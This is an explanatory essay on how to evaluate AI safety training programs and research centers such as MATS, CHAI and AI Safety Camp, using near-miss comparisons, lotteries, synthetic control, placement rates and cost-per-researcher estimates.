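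4. The jump at the cutoff is 47.5% − 32.5% = 15 points, which is the estimated effect. For people near the line, the counterfactual share is 15/47.5, or about a third.

In practice, some accepted applicants decline their places and some rejected ones get in by another route. Suppose that crossing the cutoff raises the chance of attending from 10% to 85%. The 15-point jump comes from only 75% of the people at the cutoff, so the effect of attending is 15/0.75 = 20 points. Statisticians call this a *fuzzy* design. The estimate becomes unreliable when the cutoff hardly changes who attends, because the evaluator is dividing by a number near zero.

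The method assumes that people just above and just below the line would have done about equally well under equal treatment. This is quite plausible for research funding, unless reviewers nudge favorites over the line. *The Costs of Competition in Distributing Scarce Research Funds* (Schweiger, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) reviewed evidence that peer reviewers may be able to separate good proposals from flawed ones but have more trouble ranking the best. The best rejected proposals did as well on average as the accepted ones, measured by publications and citations.

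A little evidence of the same kind comes from AI safety. One senior researcher looked back at early impressions of 60 junior researchers. The average rating hardly changed, but the changes in individual ratings had a standard deviation of 1.37 on a ten-point scale. Of the two who turned out strongest, one had first seemed somewhat above average and the other below average.

### A near-miss study of Dutch research grants

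*The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) studied applicants for a €250,000 Dutch early-career grant for recent PhDs. The funder used a hard cutoff, so every winner scored higher than every loser. The study compared the two applicants ranked just above the cutoff in each competition with the two just below it.

| Later result | Just missed | Just won |
|---|---|---|
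| Applied for a mid-career grant | 40% | 59% |
| Won a mid-career grant | 10% | 26% |
| Full professor by 2018 | 19% | 28% |

After eight years, the narrow winners had also received about €180,000 more in later grants than the narrow losers, not counting the original €250,000. Chances of winning a mid-career grant jumped only at the funding line. If differences in ability had caused that jump, they would probably have produced gaps between other neighboring ranks too.

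Part of the gap arose because fewer of the narrow losers applied for a mid-career grant. Among those who did apply, about 25% of the narrow losers won, compared with 44% of the narrow winners. If the winners' applications had succeeded only at the losers' rate, about 15% of the winners would have received a mid-career grant instead of 26%. By this rough calculation, applying more often explains about 5 points of the 16-point gap. The rest could reflect the prestige of the first grant or better proposals written with its help.

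Bol and colleagues found no jump at the funding line in publications, citations or the h-index, a measure that combines the two. An evaluator who looked only at papers would therefore have missed the grants' large effect on careers. For a funder who wants more or better research, that effect is less encouraging than it looks, because mid-career grants and professorships are limited in number. If one applicant's chances rise, somebody else's usually fall, so the early grant may mostly have changed who got those grants and posts.

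The comparison may also overstate the effect because rejection seems to have discouraged some near-miss applicants from applying again. Without the program, nobody would have been rejected. The study measures the difference between winning and losing a competition, which could be larger than the difference between having the program and not having it.

*The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding*, a preprint, repeated the analysis with about 110,000 applications to six funders in Europe and North America. Overall, 26% of applicants who won an early grant won a later one, compared with 15% of those who didn't. Among applicants near the funding line, the figures were 20% and 18%. Most of these programs had no hard cutoff, so this comparison is less reliable than the Dutch one, but it still suggests that simply comparing all winners and losers would have overstated the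 effect several times over.

The preprint also found that, among people near the funding line who applied again, those who had lost the first time had the more highly cited papers. This is more likely to be because the weaker losers had dropped out than because early failure makes people better scientists. Similarly, comparing MATS fellows only with rejected applicants who still work in AI safety could make MATS look worse than it is, because the rejected applicants who persisted may be unusually good. The comparison has to include everyone who originally applied, including those who left.

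### Drawing lots

Randomization gives the strongest evidence. A funder decides which applicants are good enough, then draws lots among them. With 200 qualified applicants for 100 places, the funded and unfunded groups would differ only by chance at the start, and the difference in their later results would estimate the average effect on all qualified applicants, including the best ones. This requires more qualified applicants than places, and the funder should tell applicants about the lottery before they apply.

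Kidd gave several reasons why this would be hard at MATS. Mentors are volunteers who choose their own fellows, and the best mentors might leave if MATS assigned them fellows at random. Results such as new organizations and senior appointments take 6 to 18 months to appear. He also thought that accepting slightly weaker fellows could do lasting harm because so little time remains before very powerful AI. Others worried that a lottery would be unfair to the top candidate.

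A program could avoid much of this with a smaller lottery, admitting its clear favorites as usual and drawing lots only among applicants it found hard to choose between. Mentors would lose very little, since they had no strong preference among those applicants. But the result would apply only to borderline applicants, as with regression discontinuity.

Short grants and fellowships suit these methods because they produce many decisions of the same kind. The LTFF's managers scored every application, so the fund's records should include applicants just below the funding line as well as just above it. UK AISI funded 60 of the 101 applications it shortlisted for its Alignment Project and turned down 41. If it recorded how it ranked them, it could start a near-miss comparison. With groups that small, however, it could reliably detect only differences of about 28 percentage points or more in a yes-or-no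 outcome. Many of the 41 might also find money elsewhere, which would help to answer whether another funder would have paid.

### What training programs have published

For the 2026 audit, an evaluation specialist new to AI safety checked what 17 training programs, including MATS, ARENA and BlueDot Impact, had made public. The auditor counted at least $70 million in funding for such programs.

| Published practice | Programs out of 17 |
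|---|---|
| Any comparison group or follow-up of rejected applicants | 0 |
| Outcome measures chosen before a cohort began | 0 |
| Response rate for the survey behind its claims | 2 |
| Caveats alongside the headline figure | 2 |
| Full cost per outcome | 1 |

Every program that mentioned a counterfactual had estimated it by asking participants. BlueDot Impact, which has raised $35 million, stated that 25% of its graduates take up "impactful roles" within six months, but did not define the term or give the number of graduates. AI Safety Camp, which has a much smaller budget, was the only one to commission an outside assessment and publish it in full. The auditor concluded that better-funded programs seemed to evaluate themselves less rigorously. Kidd replied that AI Safety Camp probably commissioned the assessment because it was struggling to raise money, and that richer programs had less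 reason to. That is plausible, but it also means that funders were not requiring such evidence.

The auditor proposed a retrospective regression discontinuity study. Programs would use old application scores to compare what people on either side of the cutoff score were doing 18 months after the decision. The main outcome would be full-time work on AI safety, and the second would be publications. Much of this information is on LinkedIn and in conference proceedings, so nobody would have to answer a survey. Programs would need applicants' fresh consent or another documented legal basis for using the scores this way, and would not report individual results.

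The main difficulty is small samples. In the invented example above, the near-miss comparison had 40 people on each side and found a difference of 20 points. The 95% margin of error was about 21 points either way, so even a difference that large is consistent with no effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true 15-point difference, a simple comparison needs about 165 people on each side. Regression discontinuity needs more people because it also has to estimate the slopes.

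The auditor recommended pooling several programs because their cohorts were small, with 12 to 16 people at LASR Labs, about 30 at ARENA and 60 at MATS (which is now twice that size). A pooled result would show whether such programs work on average, but not which ones do. One commenter feared that a small study would find no significant effect and that readers would conclude the programs had failed. Another pointed out that this would be a misreading, since a small study can be too imprecise to detect a real effect.

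Other commenters thought the design would measure the wrong people. A commenter who works with ML4Good said that its three best participants often matter more than the other 12 combined, and no study of borderline applicants would include them. The auditor replied that the best applicants are the most likely to have found safety jobs anyway, so the program may make the least difference to them. That is a good answer if the outcome is entering the field, but a weaker one if the program improves a brilliant researcher's work or starts it a year sooner, which could be worth more than several extra entrants.

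The same commenter said that ML4Good's cutoff isn't arbitrary, because it accepts whoever passes a fixed standard. This doesn't matter much, since regression discontinuity only requires that people just above and below the standard are similar, and the commenter expected that they were. Inconsistent scoring is a bigger problem for a pooled study. A manager with technical hiring experience described panelists who used the same scale to measure different things without realizing it.

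A program could also manipulate a retrospective study by running the analysis privately and handing over its data only if the results were favorable. The auditor therefore recommended publishing the outcome definitions and analysis plan before anyone sees the data, and having the outcomes recorded by someone who doesn't know which applicants were admitted. With enough applicants, a study with those safeguards would be far better than a survey of participants and would not require any program to change how it admits people.

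### Whether MATS could make the comparison

No program seems to have published a comparison of accepted and rejected applicants since the audit. ML4Good's impact assessment includes a survey response rate and a full cost per outcome, but no comparison group. ML4Good said it would aim to have one for its next cohort.

MATS has published the most detailed information about how it selects people. MATS (2026) analyzed applications from five cohorts, with a focus on the summer 2026 round. About 2,200 people applied, about 600 reached the final stage through their scores, and MATS made about 120 offers and put 63 more people on a waiting list. The analysis links applications to mentors' ratings and later publications, but only for people who became fellows. MATS did the analysis to improve selection, so it doesn't estimate what the program achieved, but it does give a good idea of what a near-miss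 study would involve.

MATS's *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* offers some support for treating people near the cutoff as similar. Information from applications explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' ratings in three cohorts, and those figures are probably too high because each cohort had only 55 to 67 fellows. MATS concluded that fine distinctions among the top fifth of applicants are "largely guesswork". But mentors rated only people who got in, so applications might predict performance better across the whole pool.

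The most obvious cutoff, the composite score needed to reach MATS's final selection stage, would be a poor one to use. In the largest track, this score combined research skills, technical ability and soft skills, and it largely determined who reached the final stage. Mentors then made their own ranked lists. MATS's *Part A — Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* reports that none of the 14 lowest-scoring applicants who advanced in the normal way made any mentor's list. Crossing the cutoff therefore made almost no difference to whether someone became a fellow, and the fuzzy calculation would have to divide by that near-zero difference. MATS also let well over 100 people through to the final stage by other routes.

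The relevant cutoff, between offers and the waiting list, was different for each mentor. An evaluator could compare the last person each mentor accepted with the first person that mentor did not accept, then combine the results across mentors. Even a crude comparison of all 120 people with offers and all 63 on the waiting list could reliably detect only differences of a little over 20 percentage points or more. Combining several cohorts would help, although mentors reviewed applications differently in earlier rounds.

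Some rejected applicants also reapply. MATS's *B8 — Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* counts 567 people in the 2026 round who had applied before, about a quarter of the total, and they were more than twice as likely as first-time applicants to make a mentor's list. Some people in the comparison group would therefore become fellows later, and others would join ARENA or a similar program. If the evaluator ignored this, MATS would look less effective than it was. Moving those people into the funded group would reintroduce selection effects, because persistent applicants are probably more committed. The usual solution is to keep everyone in the group the first decision put them in and adjust for later participation, as in the fuzzy design.

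### What could be done for a center

None of these methods works for CHAI's first grant, because Open Philanthropy negotiated with one professor who already wanted to work on AI safety. It did not choose from a ranked list of proposed centers, so no center narrowly missed funding and there was nothing to randomize. Collecting more data on CHAI would not change this, because CHAI is a single case. The remaining methods compare CHAI's students with similar students, or Berkeley as a whole with similar universities.

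#### Students who went elsewhere

Some people whom Berkeley admitted to study with CHAI's faculty must have chosen another university. They passed the same selection as those who came, so an evaluator could compare the two groups' later careers. This tracking is feasible, at least with the university's cooperation. Economists have used public records to follow 6,320 applicants to a leading economics PhD program and to check whether some of the earlier applicants became assistant professors.

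This comparison is weakened by the fact that students chose where to go, and those who picked CHAI were probably more interested in AI safety than those who went elsewhere. An evaluator could reduce this problem by matching students whose application essays expressed similar interest in safety, since applicants wrote the essays before knowing where they would get in. It would also help to focus on students who went elsewhere for reasons unrelated to their interest in safety, such as a partner's job.

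The groups would be small, though. Even 40 students in each would leave a margin of error of about 20 percentage points, and CHAI may not have had that many. The comparison would also measure CHAI against the student's next-best university, which might have had its own safety researchers funded by Open Philanthropy.

#### Similar departments

An evaluator could instead compare Berkeley with other strong computer science departments before and after 2016. If Berkeley's safety papers rose from 5 to 30 a year while those at similar departments rose from 5 to 15, the estimated effect would be (30 − 5) − (15 − 5) = 15 papers a year. This method removes growth common to the whole field, but it assumes that Berkeley would have followed the same trend as the others without the grant. That is doubtful because Russell was already at Berkeley and raising money for safety research, which is largely why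 the center was there.

Departments unaffected by CHAI and its funders are also hard to find. CHAI's faculty is spread across several universities, and both Open Philanthropy and the LTFF have funded related work at others. If CHAI helped make AI safety respectable at other universities, as Open Philanthropy hoped, those universities would publish more papers on it too, and the comparison would understate CHAI's effect.

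*Synthetic control* replaces a single comparison department with a weighted blend. The evaluator chooses weights that add up to one, so that the blend matches Berkeley as closely as possible before the grant, and then sees how far Berkeley departs from it afterwards:

effect in year *t* = *Y*(Berkeley, *t*) − Σ *w*ⱼ *Y*(department *j*, *t*)

Suppose Berkeley published 4 and then 6 safety papers in the two years before the grant. Department A published 2 and 4, and department B published 8 and 10. A blend of two-thirds A and one-third B gives 4 and 6, the same as Berkeley. If A later publishes 12 papers a year and B publishes 18, the blend predicts 14 for Berkeley without the grant. If Berkeley publishes 26, the estimated effect is 12 papers a year.

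The method works best with a long record before the grant, but AI safety barely existed as an academic field before 2016. When most departments have published zero, one or two safety papers a year, many different blends fit equally well and can give different predictions. An evaluator can check the result by pretending that each of the other departments received the grant and repeating the calculation. If several show gaps as big as Berkeley's, then Berkeley's gap is weak evidence that the grant had an effect. Even a large and unusual gap could be due to something else that changed at Berkeley around the same time, such as Russell's own growing interest in the subject.

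#### Dated interviews and documents

Interviews can reveal reasons that these comparisons miss, especially if interviewers record the answers before the results are known. CHAI could ask new students which other offers they had and what they would have studied there. Years later, an evaluator could compare these answers with what the students did. Without such a record, people have to recall their old plans, and a successful safety researcher may find it hard to imagine having done anything else.

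Evaluators can check some of what people say against documents, such as the National Science Foundation's decision on the application Russell had pending in 2016. If the foundation funded it, a center might well have opened within a few years without Open Philanthropy. If the foundation rejected it, the case for crediting Open Philanthropy is stronger, though a private donor might still have funded a center.

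CHAI's budget plans from 2020 would help in estimating what would have happened without the 2021 renewal. By then CHAI probably had some idea of which students and staff it could keep without the new money. Plans written for its own use would be better evidence than anything it told Open Philanthropy while asking for $12 million.

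## Counting trained researchers

People who defend university centers often point to the researchers those centers train. A short project can produce a good paper, but it rarely prepares a new graduate to lead a research group. Open Philanthropy renewed CHAI's funding in 2021 partly so the center could train more students.

Counting graduates is easier than estimating a counterfactual. Even so, an evaluator can get very different totals for the same center, depending on four choices:

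- Who counts as trained? In April 2022 CHAI had roughly 25 PhD students and about five other graduate and postdoctoral researchers, according to Russell (2022), in *CHAI Progress Report*. It also had 18 affiliated professors, and CHAI's website names more than 50 former interns.
- Which jobs count as safety work? One evaluator might include a professor who studies how robots can work safely around people, and another might not.
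- On what date? Vael Gates finished a PhD in 2021 and went to Stanford as a postdoc, but is now head of community at FAR AI.
- Out of how many? Some students leave without a degree, and some former fellows never answer surveys.

A *placement rate* is the share of former students or fellows who hold a specified kind of job on a specified date. Two programs' placement rates are comparable only if both define the job and the date in the same way.

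Adding up the categories on CHAI's website would also count some people twice. Erik Jenner, Johannes Treutlein and Julian Yocum are listed both as former interns and as PhD students. Alex Turner is listed as a former intern and a former research fellow, and Pavel Czempin as a current and a former intern.

### Four PhDs in one year

Four CHAI students finished their PhDs between May 2022 and April 2023, according to Russell (2023), *Progress Report*. Adam Gleave went to FAR AI, Michael Dennis to DeepMind, Andrea Bajcsy to a professorship at Carnegie Mellon University, and Paria Rashidinejad to a postdoc at Berkeley. Open Philanthropy's grants deserve a different amount of credit for each of them.

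The claim is strongest for Gleave. He started his PhD in 2017, the year after the first grant, so CHAI already existed, and he now leads FAR AI, a safety organization. But he already had a research degree in machine learning from Cambridge and could probably have done a PhD elsewhere. How much credit the grant should get for FAR AI depends on whether he would have founded something similar after a PhD at, say, Toronto.

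Dennis started his PhD at Berkeley in 2016. American universities usually make PhD offers in the spring, so Berkeley had almost certainly admitted him before Open Philanthropy awarded the grant that August. The grant may still have changed what he worked on, because he was a theoretical computer scientist before he joined CHAI. There he studied how to build training environments automatically, to give better assurance of how AI agents will behave. These methods could also make agents more capable, so whether his job at DeepMind counts as safety work depends on how he uses them.

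Russell includes Bajcsy among the year's graduates, but she is not on CHAI's list of alumni. An evaluator would have to find out how closely she worked with the center before asking what the grant did for her.

For her first job after her PhD, Rashidinejad in effect stayed at CHAI, which lists her as a research fellow working with Stuart Russell. This does not yet show that anyone else wants to employ her, and the center could easily count her twice, as a PhD graduate and as a postdoc. Much of her published work is mathematical theory about how a system can learn from a fixed set of past data. This theory may help with safety, but many machine learning researchers study it for other reasons.

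None of this shows who paid for the four PhDs. CHAI relies mainly on gifts from various organizations and individuals, and some of its students have outside fellowships. Alyssa Li Dayan won one from the Hertz Foundation, and Cassidy Laidlaw has one from a US defense program. If an outside fellowship pays a student's stipend, a center grant may deserve some credit for the supervision and colleagues, but not for the whole PhD.

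### A longer list of graduates

Russell's 2022 report covers July 2020 to December 2021 and counts six students who completed PhDs. The correct number is five, because one of the six, Karthika Mohan, who went to Oregon State University, was a postdoc with a PhD from UCLA.

CHAI's website and the two progress reports together yield 16 PhD graduates, including Scott Emmons, whom the website lists as an affiliate and not among the alumni:

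| Graduate | PhD years | Latest post listed |
|---|---|---|
| Dorsa Sadigh | 2012–2017 | Assistant professor, Stanford |
| Jaime Fernández Fisac | 2013–2018 | Assistant professor, Princeton |
| Dylan Hadfield-Menell | 2013–2020 | Assistant professor, MIT |
| Rohin Shah | 2014–2020 | Google DeepMind, AGI safety team |
| Thomas Krendl Gilbert | 2015–2021 | Chief executive, Hortus AI |
| Thanard Kurutach | 2016–2020 | Cruise (self-driving cars) |
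| Vael Gates | 2016–2021 | Head of community, FAR AI |
| Michael Dennis | 2016–2023 | Google DeepMind |
| Smitha Milli | 2017–2022 | Meta, AI & Society group |
| Adam Gleave | 2017–2023 | Founder, FAR AI |
| Dan Hendrycks | 2018–2022 | Director, Center for AI Safety |
| Sam Toyer | 2018–2024 | OpenAI, model safety team |
| Olivia Watkins | 2019–2024 | OpenAI |
| Andrea Bajcsy | Finished 2022–23 | Professor, Carnegie Mellon |
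| Paria Rashidinejad | Finished 2022–23 | Postdoc, Berkeley |
| Scott Emmons | Not given | Google DeepMind |

The table leaves out Daniel Filan, now a research manager at MATS, and Lawrence Chan, who works at METR, an organization that tests what AI models can do. CHAI still describes both as working toward PhDs. Some of CHAI's other entries are years old, so some of the jobs in the table may be out of date.

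The placement rate for these 16 people can be almost anything:

| Jobs counted as safety work | Graduates | Placement rate |
|---|---|---|
| Safety organizations and named safety teams only | 5 | 31% |
| Plus other posts at Google DeepMind and OpenAI | 8 | 50% |
| Plus the four professors | 12 | 75% |
| Plus Rashidinejad, Milli and Gilbert | 15 | 94% |

The strictest definition is probably too strict, because it excludes Hadfield-Menell, whose PhD was about how machines can act well while uncertain of what people want, which is close to CHAI's founding idea. The loosest definition includes nearly everyone except an engineer at a self-driving car company, and many computer science graduates from any strong university might meet it. Around 75% seems reasonable for work that bears on safety at all, but an evaluator should give the stricter figures next to it.

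Of the 13 graduates with a known start date, five began before 2016 and three in 2016, so the first grant cannot have attracted those eight to Berkeley. At most it changed what they did there, and it had only about a year to do so in Sadigh's case.

Shah is a good example of what such a change might look like. He began his PhD in 2014 on program synthesis, the automatic writing of software, and joined CHAI in his fourth year, after becoming convinced that building safe AI was important. The center therefore gave him a research group to join rather than persuading him to work on safety. Without it, he might have asked Russell to supervise him anyway, or left Berkeley to work on safety somewhere else.

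The five who started in 2017 or later are Milli, Gleave, Hendrycks, Toyer and Watkins. Three of them meet even the strictest definition. That is a good record, but the group is very small, and Berkeley had selected its members from a strong field.

The progress reports leave out some of the most important people. Hendrycks and Milli both finished in 2022, but Russell counted neither among the graduates, possibly because his reporting periods skip January to April 2022. Adding the six graduates in one report to the four in the other would therefore miss Hendrycks, who directs one of the best-known AI safety nonprofits.

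Students who leave without a degree are even easier to miss. Of the roughly 25 PhD students CHAI had in April 2022, ten are still on its list of current students, and another eleven are Filan, Chan and people in the table above. That leaves about four. Russell may simply have rounded up the total, or these students may have quit or moved to another group. Because there are so few graduates, counting these four would lower the 75% rate to 60% if they had all left the field.

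### What a survey of MATS alumni can show

In the alumni survey that MATS published in 2024, 78% of respondents were working on alignment. This placement rate appears higher than CHAI's, but only 72 of about 157 alumni (46%) responded.

The 78% is about 56 people. If none of the non-respondents worked on alignment, the rate for all alumni was 56/157, or 36%. If all of them did, it was (56 + 85)/157, or 90%. These bounds are so wide because they don't depend on any assumption about who replies to surveys.

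Narrowing the estimate requires a guess about the people who didn't reply. If they were half as likely as respondents to work on alignment, the overall rate was about 57%. Since people with good news are more likely to reply, a rate between 55% and 75% seems more likely than 78%. MATS could narrow the range further by looking up the missing alumni on LinkedIn, perhaps in a few days.

The 78% also combines two different results. About 49% of respondents had a job or internship in alignment or in controlling AI systems, while 29% were doing alignment research independently. Independent researchers usually need a grant. In an early 2024 comment on another program's evaluation, Ryan Kidd of MATS reported that 63% of past fellows had applied for money to continue their research for at least four months after the program, and that 85% of those had received it. More than half of all past fellows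 therefore received another grant. If a funder pays for someone's fellowship and then for their independent research, the second payment helps fund the "placement" that is counted as a result of the first.

If we count only jobs and internships, the bounds for all alumni are 22% and 76%. This measure is closer to what most universities would mean by a placement rate.

MATS has since reported a rate of 80% for alumni who took part before 2025, as Weronika Żurek notes in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*. MATS also said that 10% of these alumni had founded an AI safety organization. Żurek warns that MATS is prestigious and may place its fellows more easily than other programs do. The 80% rate would be more useful if MATS also reported how many alumni it could not trace.

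### A dataset of more than 600 fellows

An evaluator can avoid low response rates by looking people up. Chris Clay did this for 647 current and former fellows of nine programs, including MATS and several in AI governance. His *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* suggests that about 80% were working in AI safety.

About a third of the people in the dataset were MATS fellows, so this is only partly independent confirmation of the MATS figure. Clay could also find only people who had mentioned their fellowship on LinkedIn. Someone who went back to ordinary software engineering might well leave a three-month safety fellowship off their profile, and would then be missing from both the numerator and the denominator.

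Clay had no formal definition of working in AI safety. He used AI tools to extract the data, then judged each case by eye, and asked readers to treat the results as directional rather than conclusive. His choice of programs was also somewhat arbitrary. Some, such as MATS, are mainly about research, while others put more effort into finding people jobs. Żurek doubts that the true figure for all such fellowships is much above 80%, and sees several reasons it could be lower, especially for short or remote programs.

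A better count would draw a random sample from each program's full list of participants, including those who dropped out, and have two people classify each participant's job without knowing which program the person attended. At an 80% placement rate, a sample of 100 would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points. A funder would learn more from that sample than from the 647 profiles, because the fellows partly selected those themselves.

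### The cost of a new researcher at AI Safety Camp

AI Safety Camp puts people interested in the field into small research teams for a few weeks or months. It costs much less per person than MATS and is the only program whose outside assessment gives a cost per new researcher. The organizers paid Arb Research, a research consultancy, $10,000 for the assessment. In *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp (Arb Research)*, Holton and Yagudin (2024) tried to count the people who became safety researchers only because of the camp.

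Holton and Yagudin looked up 101 participants from the fourth, fifth and sixth camps, all of which took place online. Of these, 21 had no earlier publications but had published on AI or AI safety since the camp, not counting work from the camp project. They then removed people who already had research experience in AI or a related field. This left eight people, or 7.9% of the 101, who had plausibly changed careers because of the camp.

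A survey of participants from every camp got only 24 replies, about a tenth of the total. Four respondents called the camp pivotal in getting them to start alignment research, and another eight said it had nudged them in a direction they were already going. Those four are 17% of respondents, but 1.6% of all 249 participants if nobody who skipped the survey changed careers.

Holton and Yagudin settled on 5–10%, with 70% confidence. Their cost per new researcher is

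cost = annual budget / (participants × conversion rate)

The organizers proposed spending $60,000 to $300,000 a year, and the assessment assumed 100 participants. Each new researcher would cost $6,000 at the low budget if 10% of participants became researchers, and $60,000 at the high budget if 5% did. The summary gives the middle of this range, $12,000 to $30,000.

These figures are rough. Even allowing only for chance, eight successes out of 101 are consistent with a true conversion rate anywhere from about 4% to 15%. The assessment also applies the rate from past camps to the budget for future ones, and the fourth camp had only 32 participants. A camp three times as large might convert a smaller share of people, or might admit people who are less committed. Jan Kulveit, a researcher who commented on the assessment, objected that the camps had differed so much in format, leaders and participants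 that it made little sense to combine them. Holton had partly allowed for this by tracking only the online camps.

More importantly, the eight people's careers changed after the camp, and Holton and Yagudin inferred from their records that the camp might have been responsible. They did not compare the eight with similar people who had not attended, and people who sign up for an AI safety camp are often about to change careers anyway. The near-miss designs in the previous section would supply that comparison.

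There was also a conflict of interest, which the assessment disclosed. Arb's directors had attended the camp, and one of them, Gavin Leech, is the assessment's example of a typical researcher the camp produced. Holton investigated independently and expected to find almost nobody whose path had really changed, so he does not seem to have started with a favorable view.

The assessment compares the camp with short grants from the LTFF. Grants for "upskilling", which pay someone to study or practice research, cost about $53,000 for a year. Holton and Yagudin assumed that every such grant creates a researcher who would not otherwise have joined the field, which is very generous to the LTFF. Even so, the camp appeared to cost about the same or less per new researcher.

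The $53,000 pays for a year of someone's time, while the camp's $12,000 to $30,000 is its organizers' budget divided by the number of people who later published something. Many of those people then needed further training, which somebody else paid for. The camp may be a cheap way to find promising people, but it is not necessarily a cheap replacement for the year of study.

### When several programs claim the same person

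One reader of the assessment described his route into the field. He left his job, spent four months on a project at AI Safety Camp, attended two stages of MATS, and had since worked for about a year as an independent researcher on grant money. A camp organizer replied that he would add the story to the camp's records. MATS and whoever funded the grant could reasonably add it to theirs. A funder who added up the three sets of records would then count the same researcher three times.

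The same thing happens with organizations. AI Safety Camp's list of alumni achievements includes two founders of Apollo Research and four people who took jobs there. Marius Hobbhahn, who leads Apollo, credits its existence to MATS. If Apollo needed both programs to exist, each can honestly claim the whole organization as its counterfactual effect, but adding the two claims together counts Apollo twice.

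Of the 647 fellows in Clay's data, 139 (21%) had done at least one other fellowship, and 72 of those 139 did one after the fellowship for which he had included them. These figures leave out university centers and individual grants, so the full overlap is larger.

People connected with CHAI overlap with other programs too:

- Smitha Milli did a PhD there and then a postdoc on an early-career grant from Open Philanthropy, so the same funder could count Milli under two of its own programs.
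- Neel Nanda was an intern at CHAI and later a mentor at MATS, which he credits with helping him learn to lead research.
- David Krueger, whose Cambridge lab the LTFF helped to fund, is a CHAI affiliate. A student in his lab could turn up in a list of either funder's results.

Kidd proposes that funders judge each program by how well it does its own step, such as introducing people to the field or turning informed beginners into researchers others will hire, and stop trying to divide credit for each person among programs. Linda Linsefors, one of the camp's organizers, rejected that model because people do not move through the steps in order. For example, one project leader at the camp returned the next year as a participant in someone else's project.

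Kidd's method would be good enough for comparing MATS with a similar fellowship. It doesn't help much in choosing between a center and a set of short grants, because they cover different steps and the funder still has to decide which step needs more money.

Funders could prevent the worst errors by keeping one shared list of people, with the dates of each person's programs and grants. They would count each person once in any total and mark those whom several programs claim. This would give the right number of researchers, though it would not settle who deserves the credit.

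### Jobs at AI companies

Five of the 16 CHAI graduates work at Google DeepMind or OpenAI. Some people in the field consider these the best jobs for a safety researcher, because the companies build the most advanced systems and decide how to test and release them. Others think these researchers mainly help the companies build powerful AI faster. Even work that begins as safety research can make a product more useful and so speed up the race to build the next one.

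Whether these jobs count for or against a program can change the sign of the result. Suppose a program sends *S* people into safety jobs and *C* into jobs that make AI more capable, and that each of the latter does *k* times as much harm as one safety researcher does good. The net result is

*S* − *kC*

According to MATS, about eight of its alumni work in safety for every one who works in capabilities. The program does net good on this measure if *k* is below 8. A MATS representative thought that one new safety researcher could make up for about 100 new capabilities researchers, which is a *k* of 0.01. One argument for a low value is that far fewer people work on safety, so each addition matters more. Critics reply that much of what is called safety research only makes current systems reliable enough to sell, and may not help make far more powerful ones safe. If they are right, some of the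 people counted in *S* should be counted in *C*.

The 8 to 1 ratio is also a reason for caution about the earlier survey, in which only one of the 72 respondents said they worked on capabilities, compared with about 35 who had jobs or internships in safety. The later figure covers different people at a different date, so both could be accurate. But alumni who had gone to work on capabilities may also have been less willing to tell MATS.

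Clay estimated that about 4.5% of the fellows in his dataset, or around 30 people, worked at frontier AI companies but not on an explicit safety team. Whether someone is on a safety team is the most useful distinction to record, because readers who disagree with how the evaluator counted these people can then recount them. For CHAI, it would separate Shah and Toyer, who are on named safety teams, from Dennis, Emmons and Watkins, whose teams are not stated.

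### A few people may matter more than the rest

A placement rate counts every graduate equally. Among the five CHAI graduates who meet the strictest definition, Gleave founded an organization and Hendrycks directs one. If running an organization is worth 20 ordinary research careers, the five graduates are together worth 43 ordinary careers (2 × 20 + 3), and Gleave and Hendrycks account for 93% of that total. The multiplier of 20 is invented, but with any large multiplier, the value of CHAI's training would depend mostly on what Gleave and Hendrycks would have done without it.

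FAR AI also employs Gates, so two of the five placements depended on one founder's decision. Lists of graduates and their jobs do not usually show this.

The choice of who counts as trained also becomes more important. Beth Barnes was in CHAI's first group of interns in 2017, then worked at DeepMind and OpenAI before founding METR. An evaluator who counts only PhDs would leave her out, while one who counts interns might give CHAI credit for METR because of a few months' work, even though her later jobs probably did more to prepare her. It is sensible to describe such cases individually, with the evidence for and against the center's influence, and to give the placement rate with and without them.

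Short programs should be judged the same way. If 10% of MATS alumni really have founded organizations, it matters a lot how many of those organizations still exist and whether anyone uses their work. Żurek guesses that only a few of the AI safety organizations founded each year have much impact, though she stresses that nobody has good data.

### Many juniors and few people to supervise them

Using any of these counts means assuming that each additional trained researcher is worth about as much as the last. That assumption was more plausible when the field was tiny. Żurek expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to graduate from AI safety research fellowships in 2026. At an 80% placement rate, this would add 1,600 to 2,000 people to the field in a single year.

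There may not be enough jobs for everyone in the class of 2026. MATS interviewed hiring managers and found that organizations hire only people who can already work with little help, because supervisors are scarce. Żurek adds that recent progress in AI is leading employers to want more experience. The placement rates of earlier, smaller cohorts are therefore a poor guide to how this class will fare. Many of its members may end up as independent researchers on short grants, which would still count as a success in a survey like MATS's.

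There are reasons not to exaggerate the surplus. Many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, and some leave places empty because they cannot find enough people who meet their standard. A larger pool also lets employers choose better candidates, even if they hire no more people. Żurek's estimate relies partly on her own unpublished research, and she had been in the field for only about four months when she published it.

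Still, if the field lacks supervisors, a graduate who can supervise others is worth more than one who needs supervising, which somewhat favors centers. Four of the 16 CHAI graduates are professors. One of them, Sadigh, supervised the PhD of Erdem Bıyık, who then spent a year as a postdoc at CHAI and is now a professor himself. CHAI's PhD students also supervise many of its interns. A count of CHAI's PhD graduates leaves out both Bıyık and these interns.

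The advantage is not unique to centers, since Kidd reports that several mentors learned to lead research by mentoring at MATS. The 2016 grant also explains little of Sadigh's influence, because she was four years into her PhD when it began. A fair test would take the students who started after the grant and count how many people each is supervising ten years later. Gleave and Milli, among the first, will reach that point in 2027.

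## Counting publications and citations

Centers also produce research, and papers are the easiest form of research to count. A citation shows that another author noticed a paper, which is some evidence of an outcome, but authors also cite work they disagree with or have barely read.

### Six years of reading the papers

The longest-running outside attempt to judge AI safety organizations by their research was a series of annual reviews, published from 2016 to 2021 by a donor who writes as Larks and has a background in institutional investment. He read papers from each organization, commented on each paper, and compared the year's output with the organization's budget. He focused on papers partly because they are much easier to measure than outreach, and partly because he thought AI would become safer mainly through published work that persuaded other AI researchers.

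In one early review, Larks admitted that he had "once again failed to reduce charity selection to a science" and had subjectively weighed productivity against resources.

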